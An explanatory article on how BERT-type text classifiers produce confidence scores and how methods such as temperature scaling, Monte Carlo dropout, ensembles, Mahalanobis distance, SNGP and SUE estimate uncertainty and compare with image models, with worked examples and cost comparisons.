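# Confidence estimates from BERT-type language models: how they compare with image models, and whether safety decisions can rest on them

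## What is a BERT-type model's confidence, and when is it right?

BERT-type language models classify text. Such a model might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or a help-desk message "technical", "billing" or "spam". The model also gives a probability between 0 and 1 to the class it picks, and this probability is its confidence. Engineers would like to let a system act alone when its confidence is high and call in a person when it is low. Whether they can depends on how the model produces the number and on what it means for a probability to be right. Checking a confidence of 0.9 takes a collection of answers, because a single answer can't show whether it is right or wrong.

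### Encoder models and generative models

BERT-type models are named after the model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018). BERT is an encoder model, which processes a whole text at once and turns it into vectors (lists of numbers that represent the text's content). The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model then updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens, through a mechanism called attention. In an encoder, every token can draw on the tokens before and after it. In "the bank flooded the meadow", for example, the vector for "bank" can include information from "flooded".

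A generative model, the kind behind chatbots, processes each token using only the tokens before it as context, which suits producing text one token at a time. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that people now mostly use "large language model" to mean this kind of model.

A generative model learns by predicting the next token. An encoder can't learn that way because its information flows in both directions, so the input would indirectly include the word to be predicted, making the task trivial. Devlin and colleagues instead picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to recover them from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a blank marker. Because that marker never appears in the texts the model later classifies, they replaced another 10% with random tokens and left the remaining 10% unchanged. The training text was English Wikipedia and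 a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in all.

For years it was unclear whether their design makes encoders better at classifying, because the encoders and generative models that researchers compared also differed in size and training data. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of the two on the same data with the same recipe, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The encoders did better on classification and the generative models on generation. An encoder of 400 million parameters beat a generative model of 1 billion on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, although the larger model had received extra training in the encoder's style. The result holds for small models of equal size, and is little evidence of how an encoder would compare with a commercial chatbot model many times larger.

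### From a text to a set of probabilities

A pre-trained BERT model can fill in blanks in a text. To turn it into a classifier, developers fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on labelled examples of one task. BERT places a special token in front of every text, and the last layer's vector at that position serves as a summary of the whole text. In the smaller of the two original versions, which has 110 million parameters, this vector holds 768 numbers. Devlin and colleagues added only one output layer on top, with a row of weights for each class. Multiplying the summary vector by each row gives a score for that class, called a logit.

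Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

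*SUE* (Ficsor and Berend, 2025) gives the example of a help desk that sorts messages into technical, billing and spam. For "I am unable to log in to my account", the probabilities are 92.5%, 5.7% and 1.8%. Logits of 3.94, 1.15 and 0 would produce them, because their exponentials are about 51.4, 3.2 and 1, and 51.4 is 92.5% of the sum. For "I was charged twice and now I can't log in", the probabilities are 48.4%, 51.2% and 0.4%, so the answer is "billing", with a confidence just over one half.

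Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities. A text that matches every class strongly can therefore get the same confidence as one that matches every class weakly, which loses any information the overall level of the logits might have held about the text.

Softmax guarantees only that the numbers are positive and add up to one, so they need not be probabilities in the everyday sense of long-run frequencies. Training pushes them in a sensible direction, because the standard training objective penalizes a high probability on a wrong class. But a model that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by raising its confidence further. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues observed this in an image classifier (*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017). Late in training,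 its probabilities for new images got worse while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%.

### Why such small models are still in use

The original BERT is eight years old and remains one of the most used language models. Weller and colleagues counted 90 million downloads of its smaller version in March 2025 alone. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) attribute the popularity of encoders such as BERT mainly to their modest running costs, which matter when processing many documents. Their successor, ModernBERT, comes in versions of 149 and 395 million parameters and accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens, while older models commonly accept only 512.

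*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three encoders, fine-tuned on four public tasks, with two generative models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received the task in a prompt. The study measured macro F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and weights all classes equally. On news topics, the best encoder scored 94.6 and the best generative model 91.4. The two types of model tied on short film-review phrases, and the generative models scored higher on full-length reviews, 96.5 to 94.8. A million requests cost $5 to $33 with the encoders and $192 to $2,702 with the generative models.

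The comparison has limits. Neither generative model is current any more. The encoders were trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task, while the prompts included at most a few per class. The costs cover only running the models, not labelling or training. The encoders' speed advantage also varied, and on the long film reviews BERT and RoBERTa took longer on rented processors than GPT-4o did. Still, a cost gap of this size is a strong reason to use an encoder for sorting millions of texts a day into a fixed set of labels.

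Encoders can be much smaller still. In *Joint or Per-Option?*, Stekel (2026) trained six encoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters to choose among options supplied with each request, such as which software tool to call. The smallest answered a typical request in about 14 milliseconds on an ordinary server processor, without a graphics card.

Small classifiers also filter content for large models. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes using smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content the company's large safety model will assess, because running the large model on everything would take too much time and computing power. OpenAI does not say whether those classifiers are encoders. In such a setup, if the small classifier confidently labels harmful content as safe, the large model never assesses it.

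Another advantage of encoders is that anyone who runs one can see its logits and class probabilities, and can test and correct them. Valdes Gonzalez notes that commercial interfaces to generative models typically return only the label, or a substitute for probability that is hard to compare between providers and versions.

### Calibration: does 0.9 mean nine in ten?

The most familiar requirement for a confidence score is that it match accuracy. Of all the answers a model gives with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right. Guo and colleagues write this condition as P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. A model that meets it is calibrated. A model is overconfident if its answers are right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident if they are right more often.

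Calibration matters wherever someone uses the confidence score itself. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of an eye scan. A 0.1% chance of disease and a 30% chance both lead to the label "healthy", but a doctor would probably order further tests only at 30%.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

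ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 200 answers. On 100 of them its confidence is 0.9, and 80 of those are right. On the other 100 its confidence is 0.6, and 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 5%.

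The ECE does not show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. It also depends on the width of the bins. If the lower group had been right 70% of the time, the model would have been 10 points too confident in one group and 10 points not confident enough in the other. Ten narrow bins would give an ECE of 10%, but one wide bin would give zero, because the two errors cancel. The weighting matters even more for safety. A bin that holds 1% of the answers can be off by 50 points and add only half a point to the ECE, and rare, dangerous cases may fall in such a bin. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, which is 10 points in the example of the 200 answers.

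### Ranking: are the wrong answers at the bottom?

A second model could give each of the 200 answers a confidence of 0.7 and be right 70% of the time. Its ECE would be zero, meaning it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would be useless for finding errors because the 60 wrong answers would have the same score as the 140 right ones.

On a collection of 209 decision tasks, Stekel scored a guess that spreads its probability evenly over the options. It was right a third of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.8%. The six trained encoders were right more often, 43% to 54% of the time, but were worse calibrated, with ECEs from 6.9% to 19.1%.

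Wrong answers should also tend to receive lower confidence than right ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one, and 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance.

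The first model had 60 wrong answers and 140 right ones, which makes 8,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence (0.9 against 0.6) in 3,200 pairs and the lower confidence in 1,200, and the other 4,000 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (3,200 + 2,000) / 8,400, or about 0.62. That is slightly better than chance, while the model that gives 0.7 to everything scores exactly 0.5, the same as chance.

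The risk-coverage curve shows the same ability in a form closer to practice. It is used in selective prediction, where a model answers only when its confidence is high enough and someone else handles the rest. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate on that share. The curve plots selective risk against coverage as answers are added from most to least confident. The first model has a risk of 20% at half coverage and 30% at full coverage. The constant model's curve is flat at 30%, since any half of its answers is as good as any other.

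| 200 answers, 140 of them right | ECE | AUROC for errors | Error rate at half coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.9 on one half, 0.6 on the other | 5% | 0.62 | 20% |
| The same answers, with 0.9 lowered to 0.8 | 0% | 0.62 | 20% |
| Confidence 0.7 on every answer | 0% | 0.50 | 30% |

In the middle row, changing 0.9 to 0.8 fixes the miscalibration completely without changing the ranking. A developer with some spare labelled data can often repair calibration after training by rescaling the confidence scores in this way. Bad ranking is harder to fix, because no rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order can improve it.

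Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. The area is about 0.23 for the first model and 0.30 for the constant one. Even a perfect ranking would leave an area of about 0.05, because a model that is wrong on 60 of 200 answers must include some errors once coverage passes 70%. Ficsor and Berend therefore report the excess over this ideal curve, so that a model's inaccuracy is not counted twice.

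Calibration and ranking can move in opposite directions. On a public suite of 37 benchmarks, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Stekel's encoders rose from 7.6% for the smallest to 15.8% for the largest, while the area under the risk-coverage curve fell from 0.29 to 0.16. Stekel interprets the drop in area as better ranking of the models' own errors. Some of the drop may instead come from accuracy, because the larger models were also right more often on these benchmarks, and fewer errors shrink the area even if the ranking stays the same. Either way, choosing among these models by ECE would favor the smallest, even though the largest makes fewer errors among its confident answers.

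### Unfamiliar inputs

Both measures so far rely on the test cases resembling the inputs the model will receive in use, but often they don't. For example, a help desk may open in a new country, or a company may launch a product that no training example mentions. Inputs of a kind absent from the training data are called out-of-distribution, and a third requirement is that the model's confidence should fall on them.

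Softmax has no natural way to show that an input belongs to none of the model's classes. Rudner and Toner give the example of a model that reads handwritten postcodes and encounters a squashed bug on the page. The probabilities of the ten digits must add up to one, so the model will classify the bug as a digit, possibly with high confidence. Adding a "none of the above" class doesn't solve this, because a model learns a class from examples, and nobody has examples of everything a system might meet.

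To measure this third ability, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and compute the AUROC, which here is the chance that an unfamiliar input gets a lower confidence than a familiar one. This can differ widely from the AUROC for errors, because a model may answer an unfamiliar input correctly and makes many mistakes on familiar ones.

Good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration on new tasks. On 145 tasks whose source data was not used in training, all six of Stekel's encoders picked the right option more often than chance. Their probabilities still had slightly worse Brier scores than equal probabilities for every option would have had. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the correct answer, and the encoders' overconfidence worsened it more than their extra accuracy improved it. This is a demanding test because the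 tasks themselves were new. A classifier fine-tuned for one task more often encounters occasional unusual texts within that task.

### Two reasons to be unsure

Low confidence can have two causes. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from ambiguity or noise in the task itself. The earlier message from the customer who was charged twice and now can't log in concerns both billing and a technical fault, but the help desk allows only one label, and a thousand more training examples would not settle which to choose. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. For example, a model may have low confidence on a message full of jargon from a product that the company launched last week, though any employee could classify it, and so could the model after a few dozen examples.

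Collecting and labelling more text helps with model uncertainty, while asking the customer a question or allowing two labels may help with data uncertainty. You can't tell the two apart from the softmax output, since an even split between two classes can come from either source. Model uncertainty also doesn't always lower the confidence, as the postcode reader shows. Much of the research on uncertainty looks for ways to detect the model uncertainty that the softmax output misses, for instance by training several models and checking where they disagree.

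Rudner and Toner observe that much of the past research dealt with image classification or simple tables. The best-known finding, that modern networks are overconfident, also became famous through image classifiers. Guo and colleagues compared a small, old network with one of 110 layers on the same set of photographs, and only the old one had an average confidence close to its accuracy. An encoder model differs from these networks in ways that could matter. It is pre-trained at length on general text before it is adapted to its task, and it works on words, where one "not" can reverse the right answer. It is therefore an open question whether the lessons from image models carry over to text. This leads to the more practical question of whether safety decisions can rest on such a model's confidence, since content moderators, hospitals and chatbot companies already use text classifiers.

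## How is uncertainty estimated in these models?

One estimate of uncertainty is the softmax probability, which the model already computes for every answer. Any other estimate requires extra computing time, a change to the training, or labelled texts held out from training. Researchers developed most of these methods on image networks, and some work differently in an encoder model.

### Softmax response

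The cheapest score, softmax response, is one minus the model's confidence:

u = 1 − max_k p(class k)

The model labelled the help-desk message "I am unable to log in to my account" as technical with 92.5% confidence, which gives a score of 0.075. Its confidence for the message about a double charge and a failed login was 51.2%, which gives a score of 0.488. Computing the score requires no retraining or extra data.

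Ficsor and Berend also use the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which depends on all the classes and not only the top one. Measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), it is 0.31 for the first message and 0.72 for the second, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10. With two classes, entropy and softmax response always rank texts in the same order, so the choice between them matters only when there are three or more.

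In *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) treat softmax response as a trivial baseline. A method that needs more computation is worth using only if it outperforms this baseline.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before they go through softmax:

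p(class k) = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them less equal. The login message had logits of 3.94, 1.15 and 0, which give a confidence of 92.5% at T = 1 and 72.1% at T = 2.

Developers set T after training, using labelled examples that were not in the training data. They choose the value that makes the correct labels most probable, which means minimizing −Σ ln p(correct label) over those examples. A model may be right nearly every time on its training texts, so its high confidence would look justified there, and fitting T to those texts would not change it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the procedure does not affect accuracy, because the largest logit is still the largest after dividing by T.

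Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was the simplest and fastest of the calibration methods they tried, and often the most effective. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes more elaborate versions, one that fits a separate temperature for each class and others that multiply the logits by a vector or a matrix.

Temperature scaling can slightly change how texts rank by confidence when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two. Suppose one text has probabilities of 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%, and another has 69%, 31% and practically zero. At T = 2, the highest probability falls to about 55% for the first text and 60% for the second, so the second now ranks higher. Temperature scaling is still mainly a way to correct calibration. It applies the same T to a routine login problem and to a message in a language the model was never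 trained on, and if that message produces a large gap between logits, the model's confidence stays high.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off when training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same text through the model several times with different units switched off, and compares the answers. The answers should mostly agree if the training data clearly supports one of them, and may differ more otherwise.

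The procedure also has a formal justification. Vazhentsev and colleagues credit Gal and Ghahramani with showing, in 2016, that it amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a certain kind of model. Roughly, it averages over many networks that fit the training data instead of using a single one.

Researchers turn the passes into a score in three common ways. Below, p_m(k) is the probability of class k in pass m, M is the number of passes, and p̄(k) is the average of p_m(k) over all M passes.

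- Averaged maximum probability: 1 − max_k p̄(k)
- Probability variance: (1/K) Σ_k (1/M) Σ_m [p_m(k) − p̄(k)]²
- BALD: −Σ_k p̄(k) ln p̄(k) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_m(k) ln p_m(k)

The averaged maximum probability is the softmax response, or highest class probability, of the prediction averaged over all passes. The variance measures how much the predictions differ between passes. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

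A help-desk classifier with two classes, technical and billing, might give "technical" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 in three passes. The average is 0.7, and the entropy of a 0.7/0.3 split is 0.611 nats. The three passes have entropies of 0.325, 0.693 and 0.611, which average 0.543. BALD is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy, about 0.07 nats. If all three passes had given 0.7, the average would be the same, but the two entropy terms would be equal and BALD would be zero.

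| Probability of "technical" in three passes | Average | Averaged maximum probability score | Variance | BALD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.07 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.5, 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.40 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show how repeated passes help distinguish model uncertainty from data uncertainty. The average prediction is an even split in both rows, but in one the thinned networks give conflicting predictions, which points to model uncertainty, and in the other they each predict a roughly even split, which points to data uncertainty.

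BALD is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, or how much you would learn about the label from knowing the right network, so it measures model uncertainty. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe it as a measure of total uncertainty, but only the first term of their formula measures that. In the bottom row, for example, total uncertainty is at its maximum and BALD is zero. They also class the averaged maximum probability as a score for model uncertainty, although it does not distinguish the first row from the second.

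A BALD score of zero does not guarantee that the model's prediction is correct. Three passes that each assign a probability of 0.99 to the same wrong answer also give a score of zero.

Monte Carlo dropout needs no held-out labels or extra memory, and no retraining if the model was built with dropout, as BERT-type models generally are. However, the model must run several times on every text, with some of its units randomly switched off each time. Vazhentsev and colleagues used 20 passes with 10% of units off, and Ficsor and Berend tried 10, 25 and 50 passes.

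This extra computation is hard to avoid in a transformer, the type of network behind BERT. A transformer has dropout after the embedding layer (which turns tokens into their first vectors), in every attention head (one of the parallel units that pass information between tokens) and before the final classification layer. Vazhentsev and colleagues cite earlier work by Shelmanov and others in which standard Monte Carlo dropout beat softmax response only when dropout was active in all of these places, so the whole network has to run again for each pass. If dropout in the last layer were enough, the model could process the text once and repeat only a final step that takes almost no time.

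Dropout in the last layer can be made more useful by keeping a more varied set of units. Ordinary dropout picks units independently, so it often keeps several that carry much the same information. The variant that needs less computation chooses units with a determinantal point process, a random procedure that favors varied selections. The probability of keeping a set of units is proportional to the determinant of their correlation matrix. For two units with a correlation of 0.9 that determinant is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and for two uncorrelated units it is 1, so the procedure seldom keeps near-duplicates together. Vazhentsev and colleagues generate 100 such selections and then pick a diverse subset of them. They report an overhead of less than 0.5% of that of standard Monte Carlo dropout. However, the selections usually keep fewer than half of the units, which worsens calibration, so each selection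 needs its own temperature, fitted on held-out data.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble uses several models trained separately on the same task instead of the thinned networks. Developers run each text through all the models and average the probabilities. The formulas for the three scores above stay the same, except that M is the number of models instead of the number of passes.

The members of an ensemble have to differ for comparing their predictions to be useful. Image networks can each start from new random weights, so each member trains differently. Encoder models usually start from the same pre-trained weights, because pre-training each member from scratch would repeat the step that takes the most computation. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, for example, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) started their BERT models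 from the same official checkpoint, the file of weights produced by pre-training. Such members can still differ in the starting weights of the new output layer and in the order of the training examples. Vazhentsev and colleagues also gave each of their five models a random 90% of the training set. The comparison with image models covers whether this is enough variety for text.

An ensemble needs no held-out labels, but developers have to fine-tune, store and run every model in it. Ten copies of the smaller BERT have 1.1 billion parameters in total. Low running costs are a large part of the case for using encoders instead of generative models. If costs rose in proportion to the number of models, an ensemble of ten would cost $50 to $330 per million requests at the prices Valdes Gonzalez measured, and would lose much of that advantage.

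Ensembles also have the faults that all their members share. Liu and colleagues show this on a toy problem with two groups of points in a plane. The ensemble's members disagree near the boundary between the groups, so its uncertainty is suitably high there. Far from both groups, on one side of the boundary, the members are all confident, so their average is too. Monte Carlo dropout is also overconfident there.

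### Mahalanobis distance

Another approach is to measure how far a new text is from the training texts. An encoder turns each text into a summary vector before computing its logits, and the vectors of training texts in the same class tend to cluster together. A text whose vector is far from every class is suspect, regardless of its softmax probabilities.

Ordinary distance is a poor measure for this, because the vectors spread much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for the spread:

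u = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the new text's vector, μ_c is the average vector of class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the training vectors spread and vary together. The formula gives the squared distance to the nearest class center, scaled by that spread. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 in the training data. A text 4 units from the center in the first direction would score 16/4 = 4. A text 4 units away in the second direction would score 16/1 = 16, because training texts are rarely that far from the center in that direction.

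After fine-tuning, the developers run the training set through the model once to compute the class centers and the covariance matrix. Each new text then requires one ordinary pass and some matrix multiplication. With vectors of 768 numbers, the matrix has about 590,000 entries, roughly half a percent of the number of parameters in the smaller BERT. The method requires no retraining and no labeled data beyond the training set.

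Mahalanobis distance uses one covariance matrix for all classes, so it assumes that each class forms a cloud of the same shape around its own center. Ficsor and Berend count this as a weakness. They also describe Mahalanobis++, a 2025 variant by Müller and Hein that scales every vector to length one before measuring, so that the distance depends only on the vectors' directions. The score has no upper limit and is not a probability. It can rank texts, but converting a value of 16 into a chance of error requires further data. It can also miss data uncertainty, because it measures distance from the classes. If billing and technical messages overlap in the vector space, a message in the overlap may lie close to a center and still be about equally likely to belong to either class.

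Distance in the vector space also means little if the network maps very different texts to nearly the same vector. This can happen because a classifier can discard whatever does not help separate its classes. Vazhentsev and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by using a constraint from SNGP on one weight matrix in the classification head during training, then measuring the Mahalanobis distance on that layer's output. Unlike the plain version, theirs requires training with this constraint.

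### SNGP

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) makes the model's probabilities depend on how far a text's vector lies from the training data. An ordinary output layer bases its confidence on the vector's distance from the boundary between classes, so a text very far from that boundary gets high confidence even if it is also very far from all the training data.

Liu and colleagues derive what a model should do instead if it wants the best result in the worst case, when nothing at all is known about the labels of unfamiliar inputs:

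p(class k) = P(familiar) × [model's p(class k)] + P(unfamiliar) × 1/K

For a familiar text, this rule gives the model's usual answer, and for an unfamiliar one it spreads the probability evenly across the classes. Otherwise it averages the two, weighted by the chance that the text is familiar. If a text with a softmax confidence of 92.5% had only a 20% chance of being familiar, its confidence with three classes would drop to 45%. The rule is deliberately pessimistic. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in the later version of the work, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, that an unfamiliar input may closely resemble a known class. A pickup truck is new to a model that has seen only other trucks, but "truck" is still a better guess than an even spread.

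SNGP uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each input a predicted score and a variance around that score. The variance is small near training examples and grows with distance from them, so it serves as an approximate signal of how unfamiliar a text is, though SNGP does not compute the chance that the text is familiar. The similarity between two vectors h and h′ is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is 1 for identical vectors, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

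An exact Gaussian process has to compare every training example with every other. For 10,000 texts that means a table of 100 million similarities, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of texts. SNGP avoids this with random features. It passes the summary vector through a layer of cosines:

φ(h) = √(2/D) × cos(W h + b)

The weights W and offsets b are random numbers that never change, and D is the number of features. Liu and colleagues found 1,024 or 2,048 sufficient in most cases. The product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) is then approximately the similarity of the two vectors, so the model no longer needs the table. The logit of each class is φ(h)ᵀβ, where β is a list of weights that the model learns in the normal way. Because cosines repeat, the approximation can add periodic ripples to the predictions. Liu and colleagues found such ripples in a one-dimensional test, where an exact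 Gaussian process had none.

The variance of the logit comes from a second formula:

var(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ̂ φ(x), with Σ̂⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ

The matrix Σ̂ describes uncertainty about the weights β, and is not the covariance matrix of the Mahalanobis distance. Its inverse starts as the identity matrix I, and every training text i adds a term in the direction of its features. If 100 training texts all had the same features, of length one, and the model gave each a probability of 0.8, together they would add 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 in that direction. A new text with the same features would then have a variance of 1/17, or about 0.06, while one with no similarity to them would keep the starting variance of 1. Building the matrix takes only one pass through the data at the end of training.

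The last step turns the variance into lower confidence. The 2020 experiments drew ten random sets of logits from the predicted distribution and averaged their softmax probabilities, which is quick because the network itself runs only once. The 2022 version uses a shortcut, the mean-field approximation, which performed about as well:

p = softmax( logits / √(1 + λ var(x)) ), with λ = π/8

This is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each text. With the login message's logits, a variance of 0.06 leaves the confidence at 92.3%, a variance of 1 lowers it to 88.5%, and a variance of 10 lowers it to 69%. A text with no similarity to the training data also has logits near zero, which by itself brings the probabilities close to equal.

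A setting called the kernel amplitude multiplies all the variances by the same number. Liu and colleagues recommend fitting it on a small set of labelled, held-out examples, because a large network's fit to its own training data doesn't reliably show which value to use. The amplitude affects calibration much as a temperature does. In their experiments, it had little effect on the detection of unfamiliar inputs, probably because it doesn't change the order of the variances.

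These calculations measure distance between summary vectors, so SNGP also uses spectral normalization to help keep the vectors of different texts apart. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After each training step, SNGP computes an estimate of this norm, λ̂, and multiplies the matrix by c/λ̂ if λ̂ exceeds a chosen limit c.

The theory behind it concerns residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x and output the sum. If the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between those inputs, with α below 1, then a stack of n layers keeps every distance between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ times its original size, so different inputs can't end up as the same vector. But the guarantee is loose. With 12 layers and α = 0.5, a distance could shrink to 1/4,096 of its original size or grow 130-fold. Liu and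 colleagues call strict distance preservation impossible in practice and probably undesirable, since a network has to discard some information to be useful.

In BERT the guarantee hardly applies. Liu and colleagues normalize only the pooler, a single layer that processes the summary vector after the last transformer layer, with c = 0.95. They leave the transformer layers alone because, in their experience, pre-training on blanked-out words already makes BERT's vectors preserve distance well, and further constraints may harm both accuracy and calibration. Vazhentsev and colleagues add that the proof does not in general cover attention. So for text, SNGP relies mostly on pre-training to keep different texts apart. The image version comes closer to the theorem's conditions because it normalizes the hidden layers, but its limit of 6 is well above what the theorem allows. The method therefore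 has to be judged by experiment. Liu and colleagues report favorable results on both images and text, but in tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues SNGP beat softmax response at finding errors on only two of three text classification tasks, and fell far behind it on labelling names in text.

SNGP requires training with the new output layer and the constraint, so it cannot be added to a finished classifier without retraining. Once trained, it needs only one pass through the network per input.

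### SUE

The newest of these methods, Ficsor and Berend's SUE (sparsity-based uncertainty estimation), looks for patterns in the summary vectors that occur more often when the model is wrong. It needs labelled texts that the model did not see in training, and it works in four steps.

1. Run the held-out texts through the model and divide them into two parts.
2. On the first part, keep only the texts that the model classified correctly, and learn a dictionary from their summary vectors. A dictionary is a set of basic vectors, called atoms, from which the others can be built. The method looks for atoms D and coefficients α that minimize ½‖X − αD‖² + λ‖α‖₁, where X holds the summary vectors. The first term penalizes bad reconstructions, and the second penalizes large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Each text ends up as a mixture of a few atoms.
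3. On the second part, count how often each atom is active in texts that the model got right and in texts that it got wrong. The weight of an atom is Φ = ln[P(right | atom active) / P(right)], known as pointwise mutual information. It is positive if the atom accompanies right answers more often than average and negative if it accompanies them less often.
4. Break each new text down into the same atoms, multiply its coefficients by the atoms' weights, add up the results and reverse the sign. A higher score means more uncertainty.

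If 80% of all activations in the second part occur in texts the model got right, an atom with a share of 95% has a weight of ln(0.95/0.8) = 0.17, and an atom with a share of 50% has a weight of ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47. A text that consists of only the first atom, with a coefficient of 0.5, scores −0.09. A text that consists of only the second, with the same coefficient, scores +0.24.

The score is a sum over atoms, so an engineer can see which atoms raised it and look up the texts in which they are active. None of the other methods offers this so directly. SUE also does not assume that classes form clouds of a certain shape, and it leaves the classifier unchanged. Each new text requires one ordinary pass and a small optimization to find the coefficients before weighting them. The two main settings are the penalty λ and the number of atoms. Ficsor and Berend suggest setting λ to 1.2/√d, or about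 0.043 for vectors of d = 768 numbers, and they tried 256, 512 and 768 atoms.

SUE needs extra labelled data for calibration. In their experiments on toxic comments, tweets and difficult inference questions, Ficsor and Berend set aside 8,000 labelled texts for this purpose, as many as they used to fine-tune the classifier. A team with 16,000 labelled texts could instead train on all of them and use softmax response, but comparing the two methods on the same classifier does not test that alternative. SUE also learns from errors on familiar texts, and nothing in its formula makes the score rise when a text is unlike all of them.

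### What the methods cost side by side

Liu and colleagues timed several of the methods on the same BERT model, with ten passes for Monte Carlo dropout and ten models for the ensemble. Both took about eight times as long per sentence as the plain model.

| Method | Change to training | Labelled data held out | Passes per text | Time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | None | None | 1 | 10.4 ms |
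| Temperature scaling | None | Small set, to fit T | 1 | Not timed |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None | None | 10 to 50 | 85.6 ms |
| Deep ensemble | Fine-tune 5 to 10 models | None | 1 per model | 84.5 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | None | None | 1 | Not timed |
| SNGP | New output layer and constraint | Small set, to fit the amplitude | 1 | 17.4 ms |
| SUE | None | 8,000 texts in most experiments | 1 | Not timed |

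The time for SNGP is only a rough guide to how much the Gaussian process adds. A BERT with spectral normalization and an ordinary output layer also took 17.4 milliseconds, even though normalizing the weights happens during training, so some of the extra time may come from the software rather than the method. In the column for labelled data, "none" means only that computing the score requires no labelled examples. Every method in the table needs them to estimate the error rate at a given score or to set the threshold for calling in a person.

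## Do the same methods work as well on text as on images?

Ensembles and similar methods generally help BERT too. Three groups of researchers have run the same methods on BERT and on image classifiers. In each case, an ensemble improved BERT's calibration and, where the researchers tested it, its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. The relative size of the gains is much less clear. In one study, BERT's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs improved far more than the image models' did, but the text and image experiments differed in many ways besides the type of data. BERT's results also vary widely from study to study.

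The most detailed comparison is in Liu and colleagues' work on SNGP. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) tested a kind of ensemble that needs fewer computing resources on BERT and on vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as BERT processes tokens. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presented a software library for uncertainty methods and used it to test both types of model.

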